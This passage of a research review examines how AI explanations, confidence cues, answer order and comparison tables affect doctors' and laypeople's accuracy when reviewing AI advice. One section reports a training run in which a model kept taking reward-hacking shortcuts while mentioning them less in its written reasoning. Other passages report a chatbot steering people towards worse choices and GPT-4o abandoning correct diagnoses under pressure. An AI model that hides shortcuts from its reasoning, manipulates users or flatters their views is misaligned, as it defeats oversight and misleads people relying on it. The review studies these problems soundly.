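*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the full results of the experiment mentioned earlier, in which wrong LLM explanations misled laypeople but apparently not physicians. The 623 laypeople each judged whether the skin marks in 12 photographs were melanoma or harmless moles. An image classifier made a prediction for each photograph and was right on 10 of the 12. A separate model, GPT-4V, then wrote an explanation of each prediction, so the explanations could only justify the predictions after the fact. For instance, when the classifier mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, GPT-4V's explanation cited asymmetry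 between the mole's two halves.

Each participant saw one of four displays. The table gives the change in their accuracy, in percentage points, from their answers without AI.

| Display | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction with a confidence figure | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images with the same label | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

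Compared with the bare prediction and confidence figure, the written explanation raised people's accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by a further 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. People followed the AI more but were no better at judging it. Their overall accuracy still rose because the classifier was usually right. At these rates, written explanations would do worse than the bare prediction only if the AI's accuracy fell below about 58%. But a gain in average accuracy doesn't help a reviewer whose job is to catch the AI's errors.

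Written explanations also misled people with medical training in the chest X-ray study. The AI was right on 70% of images. On the rest, participants who saw only a written explanation were 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw only a heat map. Three radiologists had rated how factually correct each explanation was. When the explanation was mostly correct but the AI's finding was wrong, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI if they saw a written explanation than if they saw none. Checking the individual facts would not have exposed these errors, because the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from those facts.

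Participants nevertheless preferred written explanations. They also judged the AI with heat maps to be 17% less accurate than the one with text, although all versions were equally accurate. Hospitals that choose a display based on doctors' preferences could therefore end up with the one that misleads them most.

Explanations that combined text with a heat map worked better. They raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation when good explanations accompanied right advice and poor ones accompanied wrong advice. When the quality of the explanation did not match the correctness of the advice, accuracy tended to be lower than with no explanation. A manufacturer could measure this match before selling the software by having experts rate explanations for cases where the right answer is known.

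### What experts do with explanations

The skin experiment is only weak evidence that doctors resist bad explanations. Wrong predictions barely changed the accuracy of its 153 primary care doctors, whatever the display. But their task was much harder than the laypeople's, because they had to name the disease in their own words. Without AI, their first answer was correct in only 11.5% of cases, so in most cases they had no correct answer that a wrong prediction could change.

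Expertise may still protect people somewhat. Medical students who did the same task relied on the AI more than the doctors did. Xu suggested in an interview with Zewe (*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*) that clinicians compare an explanation with a diagnosis they already have in mind, whereas laypeople use it to form an opinion.

The doctors gained most from the prediction and confidence figure alone and least from the written explanation, but the difference was not statistically significant. With the written explanation, the doctors' confidence tracked their accuracy fairly well (a correlation of 0.49), while without AI the two were barely related (0.08). A doctor with a better sense of when they might be wrong may be more likely to ask for a second opinion.

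Specialists have gained a little from explanations that resemble their own reasoning. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists had a mean balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 79.9% with the AI's predictions alone and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. Accuracy rose for 34 of the dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

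However, a wrong suggestion can mislead experts even without a fluent argument. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists saw mammograms with a suggested BI-RADS category. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. A written explanation can therefore add to the already strong influence of the suggestion itself.

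### Three formats and 101 radiologists

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, the largest experiment to compare how different kinds of written LLM output affect radiologists. They recruited 101 radiologists in the United States, with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, and each diagnosed the same 20 cases. The cases came from a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and consisted of a short description with one or two CT or MRI images. The radiologists typed their own diagnoses instead of choosing from the quiz's options.

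The researchers randomly assigned 24 radiologists to work without advice, 24 to see a single diagnosis from GPT-4 with little or no explanation, 30 to see its five most likely diagnoses in order, each with a short justification, and 23 to see step-by-step reasoning that ended in one diagnosis. They left GPT-4's errors in the advice.

| What the radiologists saw | GPT-4's diagnosis correct | Accuracy compared with no advice (95% confidence interval) | Followed correct diagnoses | Followed wrong diagnoses |
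|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% for the first on the list | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges in the last two columns depend on whether the explanation was correct. The fourth column also gives the radiologists' accuracy when GPT-4 was right, because following a correct diagnosis means getting the case right. When GPT-4 was wrong, their accuracy was at most 69–75% with a single diagnosis, 20–37% with the list and 70% with step-by-step reasoning. It may have been lower, because a radiologist who rejected one wrong diagnosis may have typed a different wrong one.

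Only step-by-step reasoning clearly improved radiologists' performance compared with working without advice. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's errors. In support of this, radiologists who saw a list of possible diagnoses followed wrong diagnoses at least twice as often as those who saw the reasoning. However, radiologists who saw a single diagnosis without reasoning rejected wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw the full reasoning.

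Mistakes in the reasoning also didn't seem to make the radiologists less likely to follow GPT-4's diagnoses. They followed correct diagnoses 91% of the time when the step-by-step explanation was correct and 94% when it was flawed. If they had been checking the steps, they would presumably have followed diagnoses with flawed explanations less often, unless they already knew the diagnosis and didn't mind how GPT-4 had reached it.

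Part of the gain may have come from better advice. Prompting an LLM to write out its steps often improves its answers, and GPT-4 was right on 16 cases with step-by-step reasoning, 15 with a single diagnosis and 13 with the list, counting only its first entry. The researchers tried two ways to separate the effect of better advice from the effect of seeing the reasoning, and the results conflicted. When they adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, the odds of a correct answer with step-by-step reasoning were still 1.7 times those with the single diagnosis and 2.8 times those with the list.

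They also analyzed only the cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. In these cases, the radiologists' accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list, 89.6% with a single diagnosis and 77.6% without advice, and step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. This comparison may be too strict because it excludes cases where the format changed GPT-4's answer. Still, asking GPT-4 to reason in steps may have helped these radiologists mainly by improving its answers.

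The list did surprisingly badly, given that doctors are taught to consider several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. In three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis was wrong, the correct one was second. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages people from thinking of anything else. They cite research from 1978 in which people were poor at noticing missing branches in fault trees, the diagrams engineers use to trace how a system could fail. This effect could explain why radiologists failed to think of diagnoses missing from the list, but not why they passed over a correct one in second place. The cases the AI got wrong were also few and differed between formats, so those shown with the list may have been harder.

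GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups of radiologists, including the group that saw its output in the best format.

### Confidence figures and a traffic light

A confidence figure can help a reviewer decide which cases to check. Suppose an AI gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong. It marks 900 cases as high confidence, and 45 of these (5%) are wrong. It marks the other 100 as low confidence, and 55 of these are wrong. A reviewer who rechecks only the low-confidence cases does a tenth of the work and looks at 55 of the 100 errors. The other 45 errors are marked as high confidence, and the reviewer may be less likely to catch them than if the AI had shown no confidence figure.

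Confidence figures are calibrated if advice marked 95% is right 95% of the time. An AI that is right 90% of the time could display "90%" on every case and be perfectly calibrated, but the figure would not help reviewers choose which cases to recheck.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial by the Lahore group that had earlier tested physicians with flawed ChatGPT advice, used a warning cue that combined general information about ChatGPT's accuracy with a rating for each case. Before starting, physicians saw ChatGPT's average accuracy on standard medical tests, which was meant to give them realistic expectations. With each recommendation, they then saw an accuracy rating for that case and a traffic light, with red for low confidence. The researchers calculated the case rating by averaging ratings from three LLMs from different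 model families instead of having ChatGPT rate itself, presumably because models from different families are less likely to make the same mistakes.

Like the earlier trial, this one gave physicians with AI training six written cases with optional recommendations, but the recommendations now came from ChatGPT-5.1. This time, all 72 physicians received serious planted errors in three of the six recommendations, and only one of the two groups saw the cue. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

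This difference is an average over correct and wrong advice. If the cue had no effect when the advice was correct, it must have raised scores by about 15 points on the three flawed cases. The gain on those cases must have been larger if amber and red lights also made physicians doubt correct advice, and smaller if green lights encouraged them to use it. In the earlier trial, flawed recommendations lowered physicians' scores by 14.0 points over six cases, so the cue might recover about half of such a loss, although the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT.

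The result is encouraging, but planted errors may be unusually easy for other models to detect. ChatGPT did not make these mistakes itself, so there is little reason to expect the other three models to make them. But LLMs are trained on much of the same text, and when they all reproduce the same error from it, the light would be green despite the error. A physician who has learned to trust the light could then be worse off than one who never had it, since the light is itself an automated suggestion.

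The trial also tested both parts of the cue together, so it can't show whether the average accuracy figure had any effect. If three other models can reliably recognise a bad recommendation, a hospital might do better to withhold it than to show it with a red light.

### Reasoning that leaves out the cause

An LLM's step-by-step reasoning may leave out what actually drove its answer, even though it looks like a record of how the LLM got there. Kayser and colleagues distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing people find it, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process behind the answer. Readers can judge plausibility from the text but usually have no way to judge faithfulness.

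Training can make a model's written reasoning a less faithful account of what it does. AI models learn partly from rewards for good results, and they sometimes find shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task properly (reward hacking). *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for such shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The model then mentioned shortcuts less but did not stop taking them.

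*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from the company's safety report on a small run that did not contribute to any released model. During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about the same, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline in mentions.

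Someone reading only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was cheating less. Reading it was still useful, since even at the end the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts. Google was studying a model in training rather than advice to doctors, so we can't tell from this how often a diagnostic tool's reasoning omits something important.

An unfaithful explanation, one that doesn't reflect how the software reached its answer, can still direct a reviewer to useful evidence. If the explanation mentions a cloudy patch in the right lung, the doctor can look for the patch and consider what else might have caused it. The explanation doesn't protect against the software's errors if the doctor agrees just because the steps sound sensible.

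## Should the reviewer decide before seeing the AI's answer?

Some systems hide the AI's suggestion until the reviewer has recorded an answer, so that a doctor, for example, has their own diagnosis to compare with the AI's reasoning. This is one kind of cognitive forcing, which means designing a system so that people have to think before they can accept a suggestion.

### The case for and against

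If a doctor records an answer before seeing the AI's, the AI's suggestion should not anchor the doctor's first look at an image, and the record shows whether the AI changed the doctor's mind. Patients may prefer this order too. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* reports that people's aversion to diagnostic AI disappeared when the doctor looked at its output only after making an independent assessment.

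Deciding first takes more time, since the reviewer has to work through every case, including those the AI would have got right. Reviewers may also cling to their first answer, which would replace overreliance on the AI with underreliance. And deciding first does little for someone who can't do the task. The primary care doctors in the skin experiment would have written down a wrong diagnosis nearly every time, and doing so would not have made them better at recognising a right one.

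### From the clinic to AI

Cognitive forcing began in medicine as a way to prevent diagnostic errors. Doctors used checklists, paused before settling on a diagnosis, or had to explicitly rule out an alternative. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied the idea to AI decision support in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They suspected that people seldom think through each explanation an AI gives and instead form a general impression of how good the AI is.

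The 199 participants, all laypeople, looked at photographs of meals online. They had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar in flavour but low in carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons. For a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else.

Buçinca and colleagues tried three forcing designs. In one, participants answered before seeing the suggestion and could then change their answer. In the second, they had to wait 30 seconds for it. In the third, it appeared only if they clicked a button. The researchers compared these designs with two ordinary displays, which showed the suggestion and explanation immediately, and with no AI.

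When the AI was wrong, participants chose the same wrong ingredient as the AI 64% of the time with the ordinary displays and 48% with the forcing designs. They found the right ingredient 8% of the time with the ordinary displays and 27% with the forcing designs. People without AI found it 49% of the time, so the forcing designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the AI's wrong suggestions.

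Over all the meals, however, participants found the right ingredient about equally often with forcing (57%) and without it (56%). Since forcing helped when the AI was wrong, it must have lowered accuracy when the AI was right. A rough calculation from the averages suggests a drop from about 72% to 67%.

The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a short wait. Participants also found the forcing designs more complex, and when the AI was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The benefit was also uneven. Among people who enjoy mental effort, the share who got the whole replacement right despite a wrong suggestion rose from 2% to 11%. Among the others, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

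### Radiologists who kept their answers

Experts who have already formed a firm opinion may ignore later advice. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists checked each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the image, while the other eight had to record their findings before they could see the AI's output.

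Those eight changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers. When the AI disagreed with them, they kept their answer about 95% of the time, even though the AI was more accurate. Judged by the majority view of 10 to 13 radiologists, the AI was right on 94% of findings, and their final answers were right on 90%. Their final answers differed from the AI's on 11% of findings, and one side was right each time. Given the 4-point gap in accuracy, that 11% must consist of about 7.5% where the AI was right and about 3.5% where the radiologists were. The AI was therefore right in roughly two out of three of these disagreements.

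Seeing the AI's answer first caused anchoring. The software put a red triangle next to any finding it rated at least 60% likely. Findings just below and just above that threshold should be about equally likely to be real, yet the radiologists who saw the AI's answer first marked as present 20% of the findings rated 55–59% and 48% of those rated 60–65%. Among the radiologists who answered first, the figures were 25% and 40%, about half the increase.

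Accuracy differed little between the groups, because anchoring helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial of clinicians' diagnoses, also found no significant difference in overall scores between the AI going first (85%) and the clinician going first (82%).

Answering before seeing the AI's answer did not seem to take longer. Both groups of radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per image, but reading times varied so much that the experiment could have missed a real difference. Those who answered first still felt more strongly that the AI slowed them down. More worryingly, they were less inclined to ask a colleague when they disagreed with it. For findings that they saw but the AI did not flag, they wanted a second opinion 6% of the time, compared with 11% in the other group. These rates are uncertain because the groups were small and some radiologists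 never asked for a second opinion.

### Protection or stubbornness?

Answering before seeing the AI's suggestion may protect people from bad advice, make them stubborn about good advice, or both. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) describes an experiment that could separate these effects. People who answer first should do better when the AI is wrong if answering first protects them, and worse when the AI is right if it makes them stubborn.

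Trainee teachers in China read 12 classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Half of the AI recommendations were misleading. In one scenario, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading recommendation treated the silence as a lack of engagement.

With misleading recommendations, trainees who answered first chose the right plan and reason 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for those who saw the AI first. With correct recommendations, the figures were 65.2% and 66.2%. Answering first therefore clearly protected trainees from bad advice, with no clear sign that it made them resist good advice. On these raw figures, answering first improves accuracy if the AI is wrong in more than about 6% of cases. But the threshold could be several times higher, because the experiment was too small to rule out a substantial loss of accuracy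 when the AI is right.

Deciding first may not protect reviewers once they see the AI's answer. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 laypeople to judge defendants' guilt from witness testimony. In the last of three cases, the AI contradicted the testimony. Of the 74 people who answered first, 49 gave the right verdict before they saw the AI's assessment, but only 32 (43%) did so afterwards. Their final accuracy was not significantly higher than that of the people who had seen the AI's assessment first (34%).

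Only 10 of the 74 adopted the AI's verdict. The remaining 32 chose a "medium" probability of guilt, so they compromised with the AI, like the pathologists who estimated tumour cells. In a second experiment with 260 people and nine cases, the two groups again performed almost equally once they had seen the AI's wrong assessments.

### An AI that stopped working

All these systems made errors at a fairly steady rate, but a system in use can deteriorate, for example because of a technical fault or a change in the patients it is used for. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether physicians would notice such a decline and whether answering before they saw the AI's answer would help.

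The 48 participants, described in the paper as physicians, included 18 final-year medical students. Each participant listened to 40 recordings of heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal. The recordings came in four blocks of ten, and the AI classified 90% correctly in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the fourth. The researchers had told all participants that the AI was 96% accurate in validation.

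Half of the participants saw the AI's one-word recommendation before each recording. The other half listened first, classified the recording and rated their confidence. They then saw the recommendation and could replay the recording before classifying it again. In the last block, the picture of the sound waves came from a different recording, which gave participants another sign that something was wrong.

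Participants' average accuracy with the AI fell from 81.45% in the first block to 58.33% in the last. Their unaided first answers were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, so the recordings had not become harder. From the second block onwards, participants caught some of the AI's errors and were more accurate than it was, but they were less accurate than they were without it.

Every AI recommendation in the last block was wrong. Participants who answered before seeing the recommendation were right 52.08% of the time, and those who saw it before answering were right 64.58% of the time. There were only two possible answers, so those who answered first ended up with the AI's wrong answer in 48% of cases, and those who saw the AI first did so in 35%.

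This is the opposite of what Schlicker and colleagues had predicted, but the size of the gap is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, runs from about −2 to 27 points. The two groups' accuracy changed differently over the four blocks (p = 0.037) but did not differ significantly overall. The experiment is therefore better evidence that answering first didn't help than that it did harm.

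Few participants realised that the AI was failing. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 mentioned a decline unprompted, and 18 reported one when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Participants who answered first also became less confident in their first answers as the AI got worse, although those answers were as accurate as before. They seem to have blamed themselves for the growing number of disagreements with the AI.

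### What could explain the different results

The table shows how often participants were right when the AI was wrong, after they had seen its answer.

| Experiment | Participants | Saw the AI first | Answered first | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues | Laypeople | 8% | 27% (all three forcing designs) | Yes |
| Fogliato and colleagues, findings that radiologists seldom dispute | Veterinary radiologists | 62% | 66% | No |
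| Agudo and colleagues, first experiment | Laypeople | 34% | 43% | No |
| Yan | Trainee teachers | 37% | 54% | Yes |
| Schlicker and colleagues, last block | Physicians and final-year students | 65% | 52% | Uncertain |

Skill is one possible explanation. A first answer can protect only a reviewer who is often right without the AI, so answering first should help most where unaided accuracy is high. The heart-sound results don't fit this well, because participants gave up first answers that were better than their final ones. Neither experience nor self-rated skill changed the results.

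Reviewers' confidence may matter more. The veterinary radiologists had a median of nine years' experience and rarely changed their minds, while nearly half of the heart-sound participants had no professional experience. If confidence matters more, confident reviewers will keep their first answers and hesitant ones will abandon them, whether or not those answers are right. The heart-sound data are public and include a confidence rating for every first answer, so researchers could check whether low ratings predict switching.

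Another explanation is that answering first helps more when people can easily see the AI's errors. In the meal experiment, the AI listed the ingredients it had recognised, so anyone who had already spotted the rice could see that it was missing from the list. The trainee teachers could compare the recommendation with the scenario. The heart-sound AI gave only the word "normal" or "abnormal", so people could check its answer only against the recording. If so, answering first would have worked better if the AI had marked where in the recording it detected a murmur. But visible errors can't be enough, because people in the guilt experiment moved towards the AI's answer even though the testimony plainly contradicted it.

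The order probably matters more when the task is harder. When the AI flagged a finding that radiologists often dispute, Fogliato and colleagues found that 73% of radiologists marked it as present if they saw the AI's answer first, compared with 64% if they answered first. For easier findings, there was almost no gap. If this holds generally, answering first will mainly change decisions on hard cases, and it will improve them only if the reviewer is better than the AI at those cases.

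The effort of answering first doesn't seem to be what protects people. If it were, more effort should protect them more. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which a chatbot tried to steer 150 people towards particular choices, such as a worse and more expensive hotel. People followed 71.7% of its recommendations without a warning, 53.7% with a brief, well-timed warning, and 63.0% when they also had to write a reply to the warning. The last figure was not significantly different from either of the others.

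The AI accuracy figure that the researchers quoted may explain much of the heart-sound result. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time and believes the AI is right 96% of the time, with independent errors. The physician would expect only the AI to be right in 0.20 × 0.96 = 19.2% of cases, and only themselves to be right in 0.80 × 0.04 = 3.2%. The AI would then be right in six out of seven disagreements, so deferring to it would be sensible. Answering first would only make the disagreements more obvious. If this is correct, physicians who never hear the 96% figure should keep more of their correct first answers. The quoted figure can't explain everything, since Agudo and colleagues gave no accuracy figure and their participants still gave up correct answers.

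### Using the first answers

Because protection is so unreliable, the record of first answers may be the better reason to have reviewers answer first. If the physician in this example answers independently, they will disagree on 26% of recordings with an AI that is right 90% of the time, and on 80% if the AI starts getting every recording wrong. A hospital that compared first answers with the AI's recommendations would notice such a jump even if most of its physicians did not, as in the experiment. If it kept only the final answers, the jump would look much smaller, because physicians would have changed many of their answers to match the AI's.

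## What do side-by-side comparisons of human and AI judgements achieve?

After a reviewer and an AI have both answered, a comparison view shows the two answers together so that the reviewer can immediately see where they differ. Some comparison views also give the evidence or arguments for several possible answers, including ones that neither the reviewer nor the AI gave.

### Four kinds of comparison

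Suppose a doctor thinks a breathless patient has pneumonia and an AI suggests heart failure. The simplest comparison view puts the two diagnoses next to each other. The doctor sees that they differ but has to go back to the X-ray and test results to decide between them.

A display of evidence lists the findings for and against each diagnosis. For instance, a fever would favour pneumonia, and swollen ankles heart failure. The doctor has to decide how much each finding matters and whether the list leaves anything out.

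Software can also present an argument for each answer. The doctor then has to decide between the answers without simply choosing the one with the more eloquent argument.

The software can show the doctor another reader's marks on an image. The doctor can check these quickly by looking straight at each marked spot, but also has to search the rest of the image for anything the other reader may have missed.

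### A table of diagnoses

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested a table that compares a doctor's diagnoses with an AI's. The 70 participants were US doctors, nearly all in internal medicine. They had an hour to work through up to six written cases that described real patients. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps.

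The AI was a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. The researchers randomly assigned 27 doctors to see its analysis before answering. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary resources such as Google and medical reference sites. They then pasted the case and their answers into the chat and read the AI's analysis, after which they could revise their answers.

In both groups, the AI could combine the two analyses in a table. Each row contained a diagnosis, who had suggested it and a short critique. For a patient with sudden breathlessness, chest pain and a swollen calf, the table might look like this (the example is invented):

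| Diagnosis | Suggested by | Critique |
|---|---|---|
| Blood clot in the lung | Both | Fits the sudden onset and the swollen calf |
| Pneumonia | Clinician | Fits the breathlessness, but the patient has no fever or cough |
| Inflammation around the heart | AI | Fits the chest pain, but doesn't explain the calf |

The rows for diagnoses that only one side suggested are probably the most useful. An "AI" row gives the doctor a possibility they had not listed, and a "Clinician" row gives them an objection to one of their own ideas. The AI listed five diagnoses and the doctor three, so a table could have up to eight rows. The doctor could then question the AI about any row.

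Doctors scored 75% on average with ordinary resources alone, 82% when they answered before consulting the AI and 85% when they saw its analysis first. The difference between 82% and 85% was not significant.

The paper's abstract gives the score for the AI alone as 90%, which is the median rounded up from 89.5%, and its results section gives the mean, 87%. The doctors' scores are means, so 87% is the figure to compare them with. The AI's score was not significantly different from those of the doctors who used it, but the AI's score came from only 30 answers. The trial therefore gives no sign that doctors with the table did better than the AI would have done alone.

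### Decisions that got worse

The graders gave up to 19 points per case, including 15 for the list of diagnoses and the evidence. The other four were for the final diagnosis and the next steps, which Everett and colleagues call clinically actionable because they would affect what happens to the patient.

On these four points, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher than those who answered first (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). Those who answered first still improved on their own initial answers by 14.9 percentage points. Their actionable score rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12 (8%). In total, they gained 102 points and lost 13, or about one point lost for every eight gained.

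That is a good trade if all points matter equally. But losing one point could mean a slightly less specific diagnosis or a missing urgent test, and the trial did not measure how much harm the worse answers would have caused.

### What the trial can't show about the table

No group used the same AI without the comparison table, so the trial can't show whether the table helped. Doctors might have done just as well by reading the AI's list of diagnoses alone. Not all of them saw the table, because it was optional for those who saw the AI's analysis first, and the AI failed to produce it in 10% of the other group's cases. The group with the optional table did at least as well as the group meant to see it every time.

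Everett and colleagues nevertheless credit the design of their system. In an earlier trial with the same cases and scoring, doctors did not improve significantly when they used ordinary ChatGPT, although the AI alone did about equally well in both trials. But 32% of the doctors in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the new one. The researchers also showed the new group how to paste the whole case into the chat. Either difference, rather than the table, could explain the better results.

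The 75% baseline is another problem, because it comes from the first answers of the doctors who later consulted the AI. Some might have improved their answers on a second look without any help. They may also have put less effort into a first answer they knew they could revise. A better trial would have all doctors answer first, then randomly give each one the AI's list with the table, the list alone, or only time to reconsider.

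### When the AI copies the clinician

When doctors answered first, the AI received their answers along with the case, so a diagnosis labelled "Both" in the table may not have come from two separate analyses. The AI's instructions were to complete its own analysis before considering the doctors' answers.

Everett and colleagues checked a sample of 58 cases to see whether the doctor's three diagnoses influenced the AI's supposedly independent list. The list contained all three in 14 of the 29 cases (48%) where the AI had seen them, and in 1 of the 29 (3%) where it had not. The sample covered only two of the six patients, but the difference is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

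A diagnosis labelled "Both" may therefore be the doctor's own idea repeated by the AI. The doctor would then take the agreement as confirmation, though it is not evidence that the diagnosis is right. Answering first, which keeps the doctor from anchoring on the AI, led the AI in this system to anchor on the doctor's answer.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) found in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* that this effect depends heavily on the model. They gave 21 versions of eight models 61 published cases, with and without a clinician's notes. Some of the notes were misleading and left out the correct diagnosis. When given these notes, GPT-4o included the correct diagnosis in its own list 29.8 percentage points less often. The average drop across all versions was 5.4 points, and Gemini 3 Pro's results hardly changed.

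The misleading notes also proposed harmful next steps, some of which experts had rated as potentially fatal. Over 20 runs of each case, GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal steps at least once, compared with 11% for Gemini 3 Pro on its high reasoning setting.

Some models also tended to switch to whatever diagnosis a clinician argued for. GPT-4o always switched to the correct diagnosis when the clinician argued for it. But when it was already right and the clinician argued for a plausible wrong diagnosis, it switched in 97% of cases, so a doctor learns nothing from persuading it. The versions of GPT-5 that reasoned before answering gave up a correct diagnosis in only 6–7% of cases, but they also accepted a correction in only 26–28%.

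Lopez and colleagues found that telling the model the clinician was unsure largely restored the accuracy lost to misleading notes in the three models where they tried it. They also recommend getting the AI's diagnoses before entering the clinician's when using a model that agrees too easily. The software could save the AI's list and hide it until the clinician has answered, so that "Both" would mark diagnoses that each had reached without influence from the other.

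### Two readers' marks on one mammogram

A reviewer may also judge a mark differently depending on who made it. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, using mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Four radiologists each acted as second reader for every case. They saw boxes around areas a first reader had found suspicious, and could confirm boxes, dismiss them or add their own.

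The first reader was a commercial AI for about half of the women and one of five other radiologists for the rest. All the boxes looked the same, and the researchers revealed their source in only half of the cases.

Second readers corrected a first reader's error in 19.1% of cases when they knew whether the first reader was an AI or a radiologist, and in 13.6% when they did not. These percentages look low because they include cases with no error to correct. Counting each breast separately, the second readers corrected 213 of 446 errors, or 48%. The abstract attributes the higher rate to knowing that the first reader was an AI, but both percentages appear to include cases where the first reader was a radiologist, so they don't show that the "AI" label alone made second readers more careful.

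The second readers seemed to handle the AI's errors better than their colleagues'. After the researchers adjusted for whether the first reading was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI had read first as when a radiologist had (odds ratio 2.14, 95% confidence interval 1.45 to 3.15). Yet the final decisions were less accurate after an AI's reading (80.8%) than after a radiologist's (85.0%).

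Both results can be true because the AI made many more errors to begin with. The table converts the average accuracies into errors per 1,000 breasts.

| First reader | Errors after first reading | Errors after second reading | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 260 | 192 | 68 |
| Radiologist | 155 | 150 | 5 |

The second readers removed far more errors after the AI's readings, but not enough to offset the AI's 105 extra errors. These figures are approximate because the paper's full count of outcomes implies more first-reader errors than these averages do.

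Most of the AI's extra errors were false alarms. The researchers had set its threshold so that it would find about as many cancers as the radiologists did. At that setting, its specificity was 71.5%, compared with 84.5% for the radiologists.

Some of these false alarms were easy to recognise. Second readers dismissed 63% of the AI's boxes around large, harmless calcium deposits, but only 21% of those around benign masses. They may have corrected the AI more often because its errors were more obvious, rather than because they trusted it less. The statistical adjustment accounted for whether the first reading was wrong, but not for how obvious the error was.

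Second readers also dismissed boxes around real cancers in 13 readings, and the AI had drawn all of those boxes. This helps explain why second reading raised sensitivity to 90.7% where a radiologist had gone first but to only 85.2% where the AI had, even though the two had found almost the same share of cancers on first reading (84.3% and 83.6%). Knowing the source doesn't account for the dismissals, since seven happened when it was disclosed and six when it was concealed. The AI's many false alarms may have led readers to doubt its correct marks too. If so, a stricter threshold might help readers keep more of the cancers the AI finds, although the AI would find fewer.

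### Evidence without a recommendation

In these comparison views, the AI has already given an answer, which the reviewer may copy or resist. Miller (2023) proposes in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* that software should usually leave its answer out. Under this approach, which he calls evaluative AI, the person suggests an answer and the software gives evidence for and against it. The person can then explore other answers the same way.

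Miller illustrates the idea with a display for diagnosing skin lesions. Out of seven possible diseases, the software highlights three that seem likely. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the display shows that the lesion's colour, scarring, occasional bleeding and position on the back support the diagnosis. Its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it.

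This approach differs from cognitive forcing, which delays the AI's recommendation but still explains only that recommendation. Miller argues that this approach also suits how good experts think. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did little better. The trainees who quickly formed an idea and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions.

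Software needs some way to decide what counts as evidence. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, use a measure called weight of evidence. In its standard form, the weight that a finding *e* gives to a hypothesis *h* is

log [*P*(*e* | *h*) / *P*(*e* | not *h*)].

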